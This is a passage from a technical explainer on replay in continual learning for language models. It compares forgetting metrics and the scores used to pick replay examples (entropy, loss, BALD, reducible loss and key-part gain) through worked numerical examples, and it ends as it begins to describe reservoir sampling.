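# Choosing which examples a language model replays as it learns new tasks: predictive entropy, loss and information gain

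## How replay works and where the choice of examples enters

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks or data sources, without retraining it on everything each time something new arrives. Developers of language models want this because facts, languages and users' demands keep changing, and a full training run over all the data is very expensive. The obstacle is forgetting, the drop in performance on an earlier task after training on later ones. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent forgetting, because each update adjusts the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to lower the error on the current data, and those same weights hold what the model learned before.

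One simple remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples from earlier data into training on new data. Replaying all of the old data would amount to the full retraining that continual learning tries to avoid, and privacy rules or storage costs often prevent keeping all of it. Replay therefore uses only some old examples. These can be chosen at random or ranked by how unsure the model is about them, how badly it predicts them, how much it stands to learn from them, or how much its performance on them has dropped. Researchers disagree about whether any ranking reliably beats random selection.

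A language model can forget an earlier task almost completely as it learns new ones. In *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning* (2019), de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues trained the language model BERT on five text-classification datasets in a row, showing it each example once. The first task was to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. After the fifth dataset, accuracy on Yelp was 1.1%, compared with 50.7% for a model trained on Yelp alone. Guessing among the five ratings would give 20%. The model most likely did worse than that because it could choose from 33 labels across all the datasets and gave nearly every example a label from the latest one. When the researchers replayed one old example for every hundred new ones, final accuracy on Yelp was 38.2%.

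### Measuring what a model has lost

Suppose a model learns three tasks in order, and after each one we test it on every task it has learned so far. The numbers here are invented.

| Accuracy (%) | on task 1 | on task 2 | on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| after training on task 1 | 90 | | |
| after training on task 2 | 70 | 85 | |
| after training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row: (60 + 75 + 90) / 3 = 75. Forgetting compares the bottom row with the best earlier score in each column. Task 1 has lost 90 − 60 = 30 points and task 2 has lost 10, so average forgetting is 20. Task 3 does not count, since nothing has come after it. In symbols, with $a_{l,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training up to task $l$, and $T$ tasks in all:

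$$A_T=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j}\qquad\qquad F_T=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{l<T}a_{l,j}-a_{T,j}\Big)$$

The second formula comes from *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018), which studied image classifiers. It compares the current score with the best past score, rather than the score right after the model learned the task, because later tasks sometimes help earlier ones. In the paper's example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four tasks, so forgetting is 0.3. Comparing with the first score gives 0.2 and leaves out the gain from task 2. Many papers still report this simpler comparison as backward transfer, with the sign reversed so that negative numbers mean lost accuracy.

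Neither measure is enough alone. A model whose weights never change forgets nothing, but it also fails to learn new tasks, which Chaudhry and colleagues called intransigence. The two measures can also rank methods differently. In a four-task comparison in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026), replay of stored real examples gave the least forgetting in both task orders, while the paper's own method gave the lowest final average loss.

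Researchers also calculate "forgetting" in different ways. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025), for example, subtracts final performance from average performance, giving values as low as −4.9 for some methods. Forgetting figures can be safely compared within a paper but seldom across papers.

### One training step with replay

Hazard and colleagues give a typical recipe. The model is in the middle of learning a new task, and a replay buffer, the limited store of old examples from which replay draws, holds examples from the tasks before it. One step then goes like this:

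1. Draw 64 examples at random from the new task's data.
2. Draw 32 examples from the buffer and add them, which makes a batch of 96.
3. Run the model on the whole batch and compute the loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the correct output tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)
4. Work out how the loss changes with each trainable weight, and shift every one of those weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

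The next step repeats this with fresh draws. If each example counts equally, the loss on the mixed batch is two thirds new-task loss and one third old-task loss, which is proportional to

$$L_{\text{new}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{old}}$$

Other researchers write the weight on the old data explicitly, as a factor $\lambda$ in front of $L_{\text{old}}$. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) use separate new and old batches with a chosen $\lambda$ in most experiments, and a single mixed batch when they want to save time. In both cases, an update that would lower the new-task loss by harming an old task raises $L_{\text{old}}$, so training settles on weights that work for both, where such weights exist. This protects the model's earlier abilities only to the extent that the 32 old examples represent them, so it might matter which 32 are chosen.

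### Storing, retrieving, and how much

A storing rule decides which examples enter and stay in the buffer. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues wrote each new example to memory with a fixed probability when space was short. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) compared seven storing rules, including reservoir sampling (which gives every example seen so far the same chance of a place) and a rule that kept examples with high loss. They always drew uniformly at random from the buffer, so any difference in their results comes from the storing rule.

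A retrieval rule decides which of the available old examples the model replays at a given step. Most methods also make this choice at random. Hazard and colleagues describe an exception, maximally interfered retrieval, which stores examples by reservoir sampling. It estimates how much an update on the incoming batch would raise the loss on each candidate from the buffer, then replays the candidates with the largest increases.

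Choosing which examples to store and choosing which stored examples to replay are different problems, even when the same score is used for both. A storing rule usually scores an example once or twice, around the time the model learns the task, so it has to predict what later tasks will make the model forget. If it discards a useful example, that example can't be recovered. A retrieval rule can use the current model and change its selection at the next step, but it requires extra computation throughout training. Two papers that test "selection by loss" may therefore be testing quite different methods.

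If all the old data remains available, developers only need to choose which examples to retrieve, not which to store. A language model can also generate its own replay data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose post-training data is public. Its developers mixed a subset of that data with outputs sampled from the unmodified Nemotron model, partly because generation let them target abilities they wanted to preserve, such as chat and reasoning.

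The remaining decisions are about quantity, starting with the size of the buffer. Hazard and colleagues set it at 2% of all the training data, which is 300 examples for fifteen tasks of 1,000 examples each. They also reserve an equal share of the buffer for each task, so each task's quota is 300 divided by the number of tasks so far. The first task can fill the whole buffer, but its quota falls to 100 after the third task and 20 after the fifteenth. Some stored examples must be removed each time the quota shrinks. Without a quota, the rule for choosing what to store may leave an early task with almost no examples, and Araujo and colleagues found that the tasks with few examples in memory were mostly the ones the model forgot.

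The replay ratio is the number of replayed examples per new example. Adding 32 old examples to 64 new ones at every step gives a ratio of 1:2, and doing so only at every eighth step gives 1:16. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues replayed 100 old examples per 10,000 new ones, a ratio of 1:100.

The ratio seems to matter more than the size of the buffer. With a random buffer balanced across fifteen tasks, Hazard and colleagues found that final average accuracy fell from 73.4% at a ratio of 1:2 to 66.6% at 1:16. Increasing the buffer from 150 to 1,500 examples at a ratio of 1:4 added only 1.5 points. At high ratios, replay can remove nearly all forgetting, which leaves little for a better rule for choosing examples to improve.

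### What changes when the model is a language model

Much of the early work on replay concerned image classifiers and game-playing agents, which output one label or one action at a time. A language model writes its answer token by token, and the probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is a product over positions:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before position $i$. Any score for a training example therefore has to combine the values from many positions into one, and the researcher must decide whether to include only the answer or also the instruction and input text.

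A task can also take the form of an instruction. In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) put every example into one format, with a task definition, the permitted answers, the input text and the expected answer. The model has no separate output layer for each task. Four of their sentiment datasets share the same instruction, so these "tasks" differ mostly in the kind of text (film reviews, product reviews) and the permitted answers.

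Third, fine-tuning often leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so the layer computes with $W + AB$. If $W$ is 1,024 by 1,024 and $A$ and $B$ have an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. Hazard and colleagues use rank 8 and add these matrices in every attention layer.

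LoRA does not make replay unnecessary, because a model trained with it can still forget what it knew. Wang and colleagues argue that LoRA's small change to the model should reduce forgetting of knowledge from pretraining, but their own results give reason for doubt. They took a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions and trained it with ordinary LoRA on four classification tasks in a row. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 37.5% to 23.3%, slightly below guessing. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. Replay also does not seem to depend on LoRA. *FOREVER* (2026) reports that a replay method kept a 1.1-point lead in overall performance over the strongest rival when all the weights of a 0.6-billion-parameter model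 were updated, but that check used a single task order.

### Tasks or raw text

Most studies of example selection concern continual fine-tuning, in which the model learns a series of tasks with inputs and correct answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey, separate this from continual pretraining, in which the model goes on predicting the next token of raw text from a new domain or language. (They treat continual alignment, the updating of a model's preferences and safety behaviour, as a further stage.)

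Continued pretraining has no answers to mark right or wrong, and often no clear boundary between tasks. Replay is meant to protect the model's general ability, and the old data is a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens. Chen and colleagues report that training mixtures with 5–15% earlier data have consistently preserved general capabilities, and that the best share varies by task and model.

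*Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting as the rise in loss on an old text $x$ since pretraining ended, $\ell_{\theta_t}(x)-\ell_{\theta_0}(x)$, where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_t$ the current one. As the paper acknowledges, this measure detects only the forgetting that shows up on the available replay texts.

A small trial by Hazard and colleagues shows the effect on raw text. They trained a model on five academic domains in sequence and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better. Plain sequential training raised perplexity on biology from 25.6 to 33.0, while training with random replay lowered it to 12.7.

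### The two test beds

Two sets of benchmarks recur in this literature. The first consists of text-classification sequences in a short and a long version. The short version has four tasks: sorting news stories by topic (AG News, 4 classes), rating Amazon reviews (5 classes), classifying Wikipedia articles (DBpedia, 14 classes) and categorising questions from Yahoo Answers (10 classes). The long version has fifteen, adding Yelp and IMDB reviews and nine tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Researchers usually take 1,000 training examples per task in the long version, and they run the tasks in each version in three fixed orders.

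Wang and colleagues tested the usual reference methods on T5-large, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task. The scores are final average accuracy in per cent, averaged over the task orders.

| Training method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One task after another, all weights | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One task after another, LoRA | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| A separate model for each task | 70.0 | 78.1 |
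| All tasks together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Joint training on all tasks is the practical ceiling. Plain sequential training, at the bottom of the range, depends heavily on task order, and on the four tasks it ended at 18.9% in one order and 41.7% in another. Wang and colleagues recorded 57.8% and 54.2% for replay on the two versions, while Hazard and colleagues, also with T5-large, got 76.9% and 69.1% from reservoir sampling, a simple random method. Hazard and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons had underrated replay, partly because it was not given the task boundaries that rival methods were given. Two implementations of the same baseline thus differ by 15 to 19 points, so selection rules are best compared within one experimental set-up. An older variant, which de Masson d'Autume and colleagues introduced and Araujo and colleagues reused, has five tasks with 115,000 examples each, and its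 scores are not comparable with either column above.

The second test bed is *Super-NaturalInstructions* (SuperNI). Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages, each with a written definition and examples of correct and incorrect answers, and capped each task at 6,500 instances. They built it to test whether a model can follow instructions for tasks it has never seen. Researchers in continual learning train a model on a subset of the tasks, one task at a time, so two papers that report SuperNI results may have used different tasks.

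Since many of the answers are free text, the usual score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer, so a half-right answer gets partial credit. Super-NaturalInstructions is still used with current models. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a ROUGE score of 50.7 and a forgetting rate of 6.0 for Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Answer length matters for any rule that scores examples by the model's own probabilities. The correct answer in the classification sequences is one word or a few, while an answer in Super-NaturalInstructions can run to whole sentences, with many more positions at which the model can be unsure or wrong.

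## What predictive entropy, loss and information gain measure

A rule that ranks old examples for replay gives each one a score. The main scores all start from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers. They differ in what else they need: the correct answer, several versions of the model, a second model for comparison, or a copy of the instruction with some words blanked out.

Four invented items show how much the scores can differ. The model must label each item A, B or C, and the dataset records A as the correct label for all four.

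| Item | Probability of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unsure | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mislabelled | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Disputed, model version 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Disputed, model version 2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The mislabelled item belongs to B, but its recorded label is A. For the disputed item, two versions of the model are equally plausible given the training data and give opposite answers. For the other items, suppose that all plausible versions give the same probabilities.

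### Loss and predictive entropy

When the answer is a single label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one:

$$\ell(x,y)=-\ln p(y\mid x)$$

The easy item has a loss of −ln 0.90 = 0.11, the unsure item 1.08 and the mislabelled item 3.91. (Natural logarithms give results in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.) Loss is zero when the model gives a probability of 1 to the answer that the dataset records as correct, and it has no upper limit. Computing it requires that recorded answer.

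Predictive entropy requires no correct answer. It measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over all the possible answers:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)$$

*Large-scale Lifelong Learning of In-context Instructions and How to Tackle It* (Mok, Do and colleagues, 2023) uses predictive entropy to decide which examples of an instruction-following task to store. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. With three labels the maximum is ln 3 = 1.10, and the unsure item's entropy equals this to two decimal places. The easy item has an entropy of 0.39. The mislabelled item has the lowest, 0.15, because the model is almost certain of B.

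The two formulas are closely related. Each term of the entropy is the loss the model would suffer if that answer turned out to be correct, weighted by the probability the model gives to it. For the easy item, the loss would be 0.105 if the answer were A and 2.996 if it were B or C, so

$$0.90\times0.105+0.05\times2.996+0.05\times2.996=0.394$$

Entropy is the loss to expect on an item if the model's own probabilities are right. Cross-entropy is the average loss when answers occur with frequencies $q$ and the model predicts $p$. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *A Practical & Unified Notation for Information-Theoretic Quantities in ML*, write entropy as the special case where $p$ and $q$ are the same. When they differ, the average loss is higher than the entropy of $q$, and the excess measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies.

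For a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, loss and entropy agree on average over many items. On items where the model is confident and wrong, loss is much higher than entropy. On the mislabelled item, the entropy, or expected loss, is 0.15 and the actual loss is 3.91. Serra, Werner and Buettner (2025), in *How to Leverage Predictive Uncertainty Estimates for Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting*, warn that such scores are reliable only for well-calibrated models, and that many real models are not.

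Several simpler scores use only part of the predicted distribution. Least confidence is one minus the highest probability. The margin is usually the gap between the two highest probabilities, as in Serra and colleagues, but *A Benchmark and Empirical Analysis for Replay Strategies in Continual Learning* (Yang, Feng and Chan, 2022) uses the gap between the highest and the lowest. The two versions' average prediction for the disputed item is 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, so the usual margin is zero (as uncertain as possible) and the highest-to-lowest margin is 0.425.

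### Disagreement between versions of the model

Entropy can be high for two reasons. The item may be ambiguous, so that even a perfect model would spread its probabilities (aleatoric uncertainty), or the model may not have learned enough to decide (epistemic uncertainty). More training can reduce only the epistemic part. Serra and colleagues point out that entropy and the simpler scores mostly capture the aleatoric part.

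The mutual-information score tries to isolate the epistemic part. It takes $K$ plausible versions of the model, computes the entropy of their averaged prediction, and subtracts the average of their separate entropies:

$$I(x)=H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(\cdot\mid x)\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H\big(p_k(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

For the disputed item, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.86 and each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.39, so the score is 0.46. For the other three items, every version gives the same prediction, so the two terms are equal and the score is zero, even for the unsure item, which has high entropy.

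The score is also a Bayesian information gain, how much we should expect to learn from an item's label about which version of the model is right. We can check this on the disputed item. Each version starts with a probability of one half, so our uncertainty about which is right is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

- If the label is A, version 1 had given it 0.90 and version 2 had given it 0.05. By Bayes' rule version 1 now has a probability of 0.95. The remaining uncertainty is 0.21, so the gain is 0.49.
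- If the label is B, the gain is the same, in favour of version 2.
- If the label is C, the gain is zero, because both versions had given it 0.05.

The averaged prediction gives A or B a total probability of 0.95, so the expected gain is 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.46, the same figure as before.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) showed in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* why the entropy form is the practical one. They worked on active learning, in which a learner chooses the unlabelled examples most worth labelling. Computing the gain directly means updating the model once for every possible label of every candidate, so 10,000 candidates with ten possible labels would take 100,000 trial updates. It also means measuring uncertainty over all the model's weights, which is usually intractable, whereas the entropy form needs only predictions. They called the method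 Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), and many papers on replay call the same score BALD or "Bayesian disagreement".

Estimating information gain requires several versions of a model. Training several large language models is very expensive, so researchers usually turn to dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run. Yang and colleagues run each image through their classifier several times with dropout on and treat the runs as different versions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that people often use the BALD score this way even when they do not update the model by Bayes' rule. The score then depends on whether dropout makes the model's predictions vary where it lacks knowledge, which the formula does not guarantee. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) chose not to use mutual information for language models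 because it is hard to estimate for very large ones and takes a lot of computation.

BALD averages the information gain over all the labels the model considers possible, because in active learning nobody knows the label yet. Since the label is known in replay, Kirsch and Gal propose scoring an example by the gain from its actual label, which is 0.49 for the disputed item. This gain is hard to compute for a neural network, and they work it out only for networks with a dropout rate of one half.

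Serra and colleagues create variation by running the model on several altered copies of an image, then average the entropies of its predictions. This average corresponds to the term that the mutual-information score subtracts, so it leaves out disagreement between the predictions. If the two predictions for the disputed item came from two altered copies, the average entropy would be 0.39, the same as for the easy item, while the entropy of the averaged prediction would be 0.86. Two papers that both "select by entropy" can therefore score the same item differently when the model's predictions for it vary.

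To measure the wavering itself, Serra and colleagues use a score called Bregman information. A classifier first produces one raw number per label, the logits $z$, and then converts them into probabilities. With $P$ altered copies the score is

$$\mathrm{BI}(x)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mathrm{LSE}(z_i)-\mathrm{LSE}\Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}z_i\Big),\qquad \mathrm{LSE}(z)=\ln\sum_{c}e^{z_c}$$

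Bregman information is zero when all the copies lead to the same prediction, and it is 0.75 for the disputed item. Serra and colleagues argue for working with logits because converting them into probabilities loses information. That seems a weak reason here, since the conversion loses only a constant added to all the logits of a copy, which does not affect the score. If Bregman information does better than entropy, it is more likely because it measures disagreement.

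### Loss compared with a reference model

Reducible loss deals with a different weakness, the fact that a high loss may be impossible to lower. It subtracts the loss of a reference model on the same example:

$$\rho(x,y)=\ell_{\text{current}}(x,y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x,y)$$

The score comes from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, who wanted to speed up ordinary training by skipping useless examples. Their goal was to find the example $e$ that, if the model trained on it, would most improve its predictions on a set $S$ of held-out data. Trying every candidate would be far too slow. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. With $D$ for everything the model has trained on so far,

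$$\ln p(S\mid D,e)-\ln p(S\mid D)=\ln p(e\mid D,S)-\ln p(e\mid D)$$

The left side is the improvement on the held-out data from learning the example. The right side is the improvement on the example from learning the held-out data, which equals the example's current loss minus its loss under a model that has also learned $S$. Training one other model on the held-out data is therefore enough to score the candidates without training on them.

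Mindermann and colleagues then made three approximations. They trained by ordinary gradient descent, since exact Bayesian updating is intractable in neural networks. They trained the reference model on the held-out data only, and they made it much smaller than the main model. In their largest experiment, on web images of clothing, the reference reached only 62% accuracy, and they reused it for 40 training runs across five network designs. The score can be negative because the reference can be worse than the current model. If the reference gave A a probability of 0.80 on the easy item, the reducible loss would be −0.12, calculated from unrounded losses of about 0.11 and 0.22.

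Suppose a better reference gives A a probability of 0.95 on the easy item, 0.80 on the unsure item, 0.02 on the mislabelled item and 0.90 on the disputed item. The reducible losses are then 0.05, 0.86, 0 and 0.64. The mislabelled item has the highest loss but the lowest reducible loss, because nothing in the held-out data would lead a model to predict the wrong label. Outliers, items unlike most of the data, also tend to have low reducible loss, because the reference was trained on little that resembles them.

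This protection depends on the reference never having trained on the item. If the reference had memorised the wrong label and gave A a probability of 0.90, the mislabelled item's reducible loss would be 3.81, far above all the others. This matters for replay because the natural reference is an earlier copy of the same model. *Replay on Demand* uses the pretrained model as the reference for old texts, so its reducible loss is the same quantity as its measure of forgetting. Some of those old texts come from the model's own pretraining data. A pretrained model has probably memorised few of them word for word, but a smaller model that has trained on 1,000 examples several times may well have memorised a good share, errors included.

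Scoring the candidates takes a modest amount of computation. *Replay on Demand* computes the reference losses once and stores them, since they never change. Each training step then needs one extra run of the current model over the candidates.

### Masking the key words of an instruction

He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Half-listen*, designed a score for models that follow written instructions. They worried that a model trained on many instructions learns their general pattern and stops responding to the words that define the particular task, which they call half-listening. Their score compares the model's predictions with and without those words. They ask GPT-4 to pick out the key parts, meaning the spans of the instruction that fix the content, length or format of the answer, and replace them with a mask symbol. The key-part information gain is

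$$G=\mathrm{Info}(y\mid x)-\mathrm{Info}(y\mid \mathrm{mask}(x)),\qquad \mathrm{Info}(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha^{k}\,p(t_k)$$

Here $p(t_k)$ is the probability the model gives to the $k$-th token of the correct answer, and $\alpha$ is a decay factor that reduces the weight of later tokens. He and colleagues include the decay because tokens become easier to predict as an answer goes on. The formula has no logarithm, so the result is a difference of weighted probabilities, not a quantity in nats.

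Suppose that $\alpha$ = 0.3 and that masking the key words lowers the probability of A to 0.85 on the easy item, 0.10 on the unsure item, 0.01 on the mislabelled item and 0.10 on the disputed item. $G$ is then 0.3 × (0.90 − 0.85) = 0.015 for the easy item, 0.072 for the unsure item, 0.003 for the mislabelled item and, using its averaged probability of 0.475, 0.113 for the disputed item.

He and colleagues treat low gain as a sign of half-listening and replay the tasks with the lowest gain. The easy item fits this reading, since the model answers A almost as confidently without the key words, but it may also be an item that anyone could answer from the input text alone. The mislabelled item has an even lower gain because the model gives the recorded answer almost no probability, so masking the key words can barely reduce it. In general, the gain on a one-token answer cannot exceed $\alpha$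 times the probability of the recorded answer, so an item the model gets badly wrong always scores low. Averaging over many examples of a task, as He and colleagues do, dilutes a few labelling errors. But a task that the model simply fails will still look like half-listening, whether or not the model responds to the key words.

### The four items side by side

| Item | Predictive entropy | Loss | Mutual information | Reducible loss | Key-part gain |
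|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Unsure | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.072 |
| Mislabelled | 0.15 | 3.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Disputed | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.113 |

If the buffer has one free place, selecting for the highest entropy or the highest reducible loss stores the unsure item. Selecting for the highest loss or the lowest key-part gain stores the mislabelled item. Only selecting by mutual information stores the disputed item.

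Choosing examples by entropy can still put labelling errors in the buffer. A rule that prefers low entropy, to collect typical examples, would take the mislabelled item first. Mok and colleagues fill half of each task's places with the highest-entropy examples and half with the lowest, so with two places they would keep the item the model is unsure about and the mislabelled one.

The entropy and loss of the disputed item are computed from the averaged prediction, but most continual-learning systems have only one model and so have nothing to average. If that model is version 1, the disputed item has an entropy of 0.39 and a loss of 0.11, and neither score distinguishes it from the easy item. If it is version 2, the entropy is still 0.39 but the loss is 3.00, and the item looks mislabelled. This is the best argument for using several versions, provided that their predictions differ on the disputed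 items.

### Long answers

When labels are one token long, each score is a single calculation, but for longer answers the ranking of examples also depends on how the researcher combines the values from each token position.

Adding up the losses favours long answers, because every extra token adds to the total. A one-token answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. A 40-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a summed loss of 2.05, even though the model predicts each token much better. A rule that stores the examples with the highest summed loss would tend to fill the buffer with long answers.

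The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives the long answer a loss of 0.05. Hazard and colleagues score examples by this average when they choose what to store, and *Replay on Demand* also uses a loss per token. But averaging can hide a single serious mistake. If nine tokens of a ten-token answer have a probability of 0.99 and one decisive token has 0.02, the average loss is 0.40, which is lower than the 0.51 of a one-token answer with a probability of 0.6.

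Averaging can also bias the ranking in the opposite direction. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, translate, summarise and solve maths problems, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole output rose with output length, while perplexity and average entropy per token, which already divide by length, mostly fell. In translation, output quality hardly changed with length, so most of that trend was an artefact of the score. The researchers correct the score by fitting a straight line that predicts it from length, then subtracting the prediction.

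Vashurin and colleagues measured outputs the model wrote itself, but a replay buffer holds reference answers, so the size of the bias may differ. If the bias carries over, a rule based on averages will favour short answers when tasks with one-word labels compete with tasks that need full sentences. A quota for each task limits this bias because examples then compete mainly with others of similar length.

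Experiments on error detection give mixed results on whether dividing by length helps. In tests on machine translation and speech recognition, *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) found that it helped on nearly every task. The exception involved long sentences in which the models failed to copy a token correctly, and dividing by length probably hid the disagreement at that one position. *TokUR* (2025) found that dividing by length made its own score worse at detecting wrong solutions to maths problems. Length alone was a competitive predictor of errors in those tests, presumably because harder problems take longer solutions. Kuhn and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the assumption behind the division, that the expected uncertainty of an answer does not depend on its length. This is roughly true of some tasks and false of others.

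Exact entropy is also impractical to compute for free text, because it requires a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10²² answers of just five tokens. In practice people either sample some answers or average the entropy at each position. Averaging requires choosing which tokens the model sees before each position. Using the tokens of the correct answer removes entropy's advantage of not needing a correct answer, while using the model's own output gives a score for an answer that may have little to do with the one in the buffer.

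The other problem is that many answers mean the same thing. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these answers is 0.94. Counting the two correct answers as one reduces it to 0.33. Loss has the same problem. If the stored answer is "Paris", the loss is 0.69, even though the model gives the right city a probability of 0.9. On tasks with free-text answers, a score may be high only because there were several good ways to word the reply.

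### Surprise and information gain as names

Papers on replay use "surprise" and "information gain" for several of these quantities, and the same term can refer to scores that rank examples in opposite orders.

In the simplest sense, surprise is the loss on a single outcome. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) defines the surprisal of a token as the negative logarithm of its probability given the preceding text, and entropy as average surprisal. Hazard and colleagues average surprisal over a sequence and call the result "Bayesian surprise", a term that normally means something else. Kirsch and Gal define the surprise of an observation as how far it moves the probabilities of competing hypotheses, such as the two versions of the model. By this definition, the mislabelled item has zero surprise even though its loss is 3.91, because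 all versions give the recorded label the same probability of 0.02 and seeing it favours none of them.

Hazard and colleagues also describe InfoRS, a method that uses a small Bayesian linear model to judge how surprising an example is given what the buffer already holds. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) discusses "residual information surprise", the gap between the observed surprise and the lowest that any model could achieve, which is the same idea as reducible loss. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, every landing point has a low probability and thus a high surprise, but the residual is zero because no model could predict the landing point better.

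"Information gain" is just as ambiguous. Kirsch and Gal use it to mean the drop in uncertainty about the hypotheses after an observation, and they point out that an earlier paper used the term for what they define as surprise. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose version 1 starts with a probability of 0.9 and version 2 with 0.1, and the observed label is one that version 1 had given a probability of 0.1 and version 2 had given 0.9. Both versions now have a probability of 0.5. The surprise is 0.51 because the probabilities have changed a lot, but the information gain is −0.37 because uncertainty has increased. The mutual-information score can never be negative, because it averages the gain over all the labels the model considers possible.

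He and colleagues use the term "information gain" for their masking score, which measures how much the instruction helps the model and does not involve uncertainty about the model's weights. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) also describes reducible loss as a measure of information gain, with some justification. Before the approximations, reducible loss is how much information the held-out data provides about the example's answer, or their pointwise mutual information. But of the four items, reducible loss ranks the unsure one first, while BALD gives it a score of zero.

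## The case for a random sample balanced across tasks

The simplest storing rule is to keep a random sample of the old data, ideally with an equal share for each task, without using any of these scores. Its supporters argue that such a sample represents the old data without bias. The rule also doesn't use the model, so it adds almost no computation and the model's mistakes can't affect which examples are stored.

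"Without bias" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the loss is now 0.1 on nine of ten old examples and 4.0 on the tenth, an average of 0.49. A random buffer with two places misses the hard example 80% of the time and then has an average loss of 0.1. The rest of the time it includes the hard example, and the average is 2.05. Over all possible draws this comes to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 2.05 = 0.49, the true value. A buffer of the two highest-loss examples always gives 2.05. In general, for a random buffer $B$ of $M$ examples out of $N$,

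$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e\in B}\ell(e)\Big]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\ell(e)$$

The right side is the loss that retraining on all the old data would lower, so replaying a random buffer moves the weights, on average, in the same direction as that retraining. But any one small buffer can give a value far from the right side, and in the example none gives 0.49. The equation also stops holding once the model trains on the buffer, because the stored examples then have lower losses than the discarded ones.

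That overfitting seems to do little harm. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks and found that repeatedly replaying one stored example per class improved accuracy by 7% to 17%. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reports a similar result for agents that learn by trial and error. In training that lasted 900 million frames, a random buffer of 5 million frames protected earlier tasks almost as well as one of 450 million.

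In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, Isele and Cosgun (2018) argued against storing surprising examples because they show what the model has not learned, whereas the buffer is meant to protect what it has learned. They trained a simulated car to handle five kinds of road junction in turn. The car forgot earlier junctions when the long-term buffer kept the most surprising experiences, but not when the buffer kept a random sample. On a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, storing surprising examples worked fairly well, but a random sample worked best.

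### Reservoir sampling

Drawing a random sample is trivial when all the data is on a disk. In continual learning the examples arrive one after another, and nobody knows how many there will be. Reservoir sampling solves this problem. Vitter (1985), in *Random Sampling with a Reservoir*, credits the basic version to Alan Waterman. With a stream of five items and a buffer with two places, it works like this:

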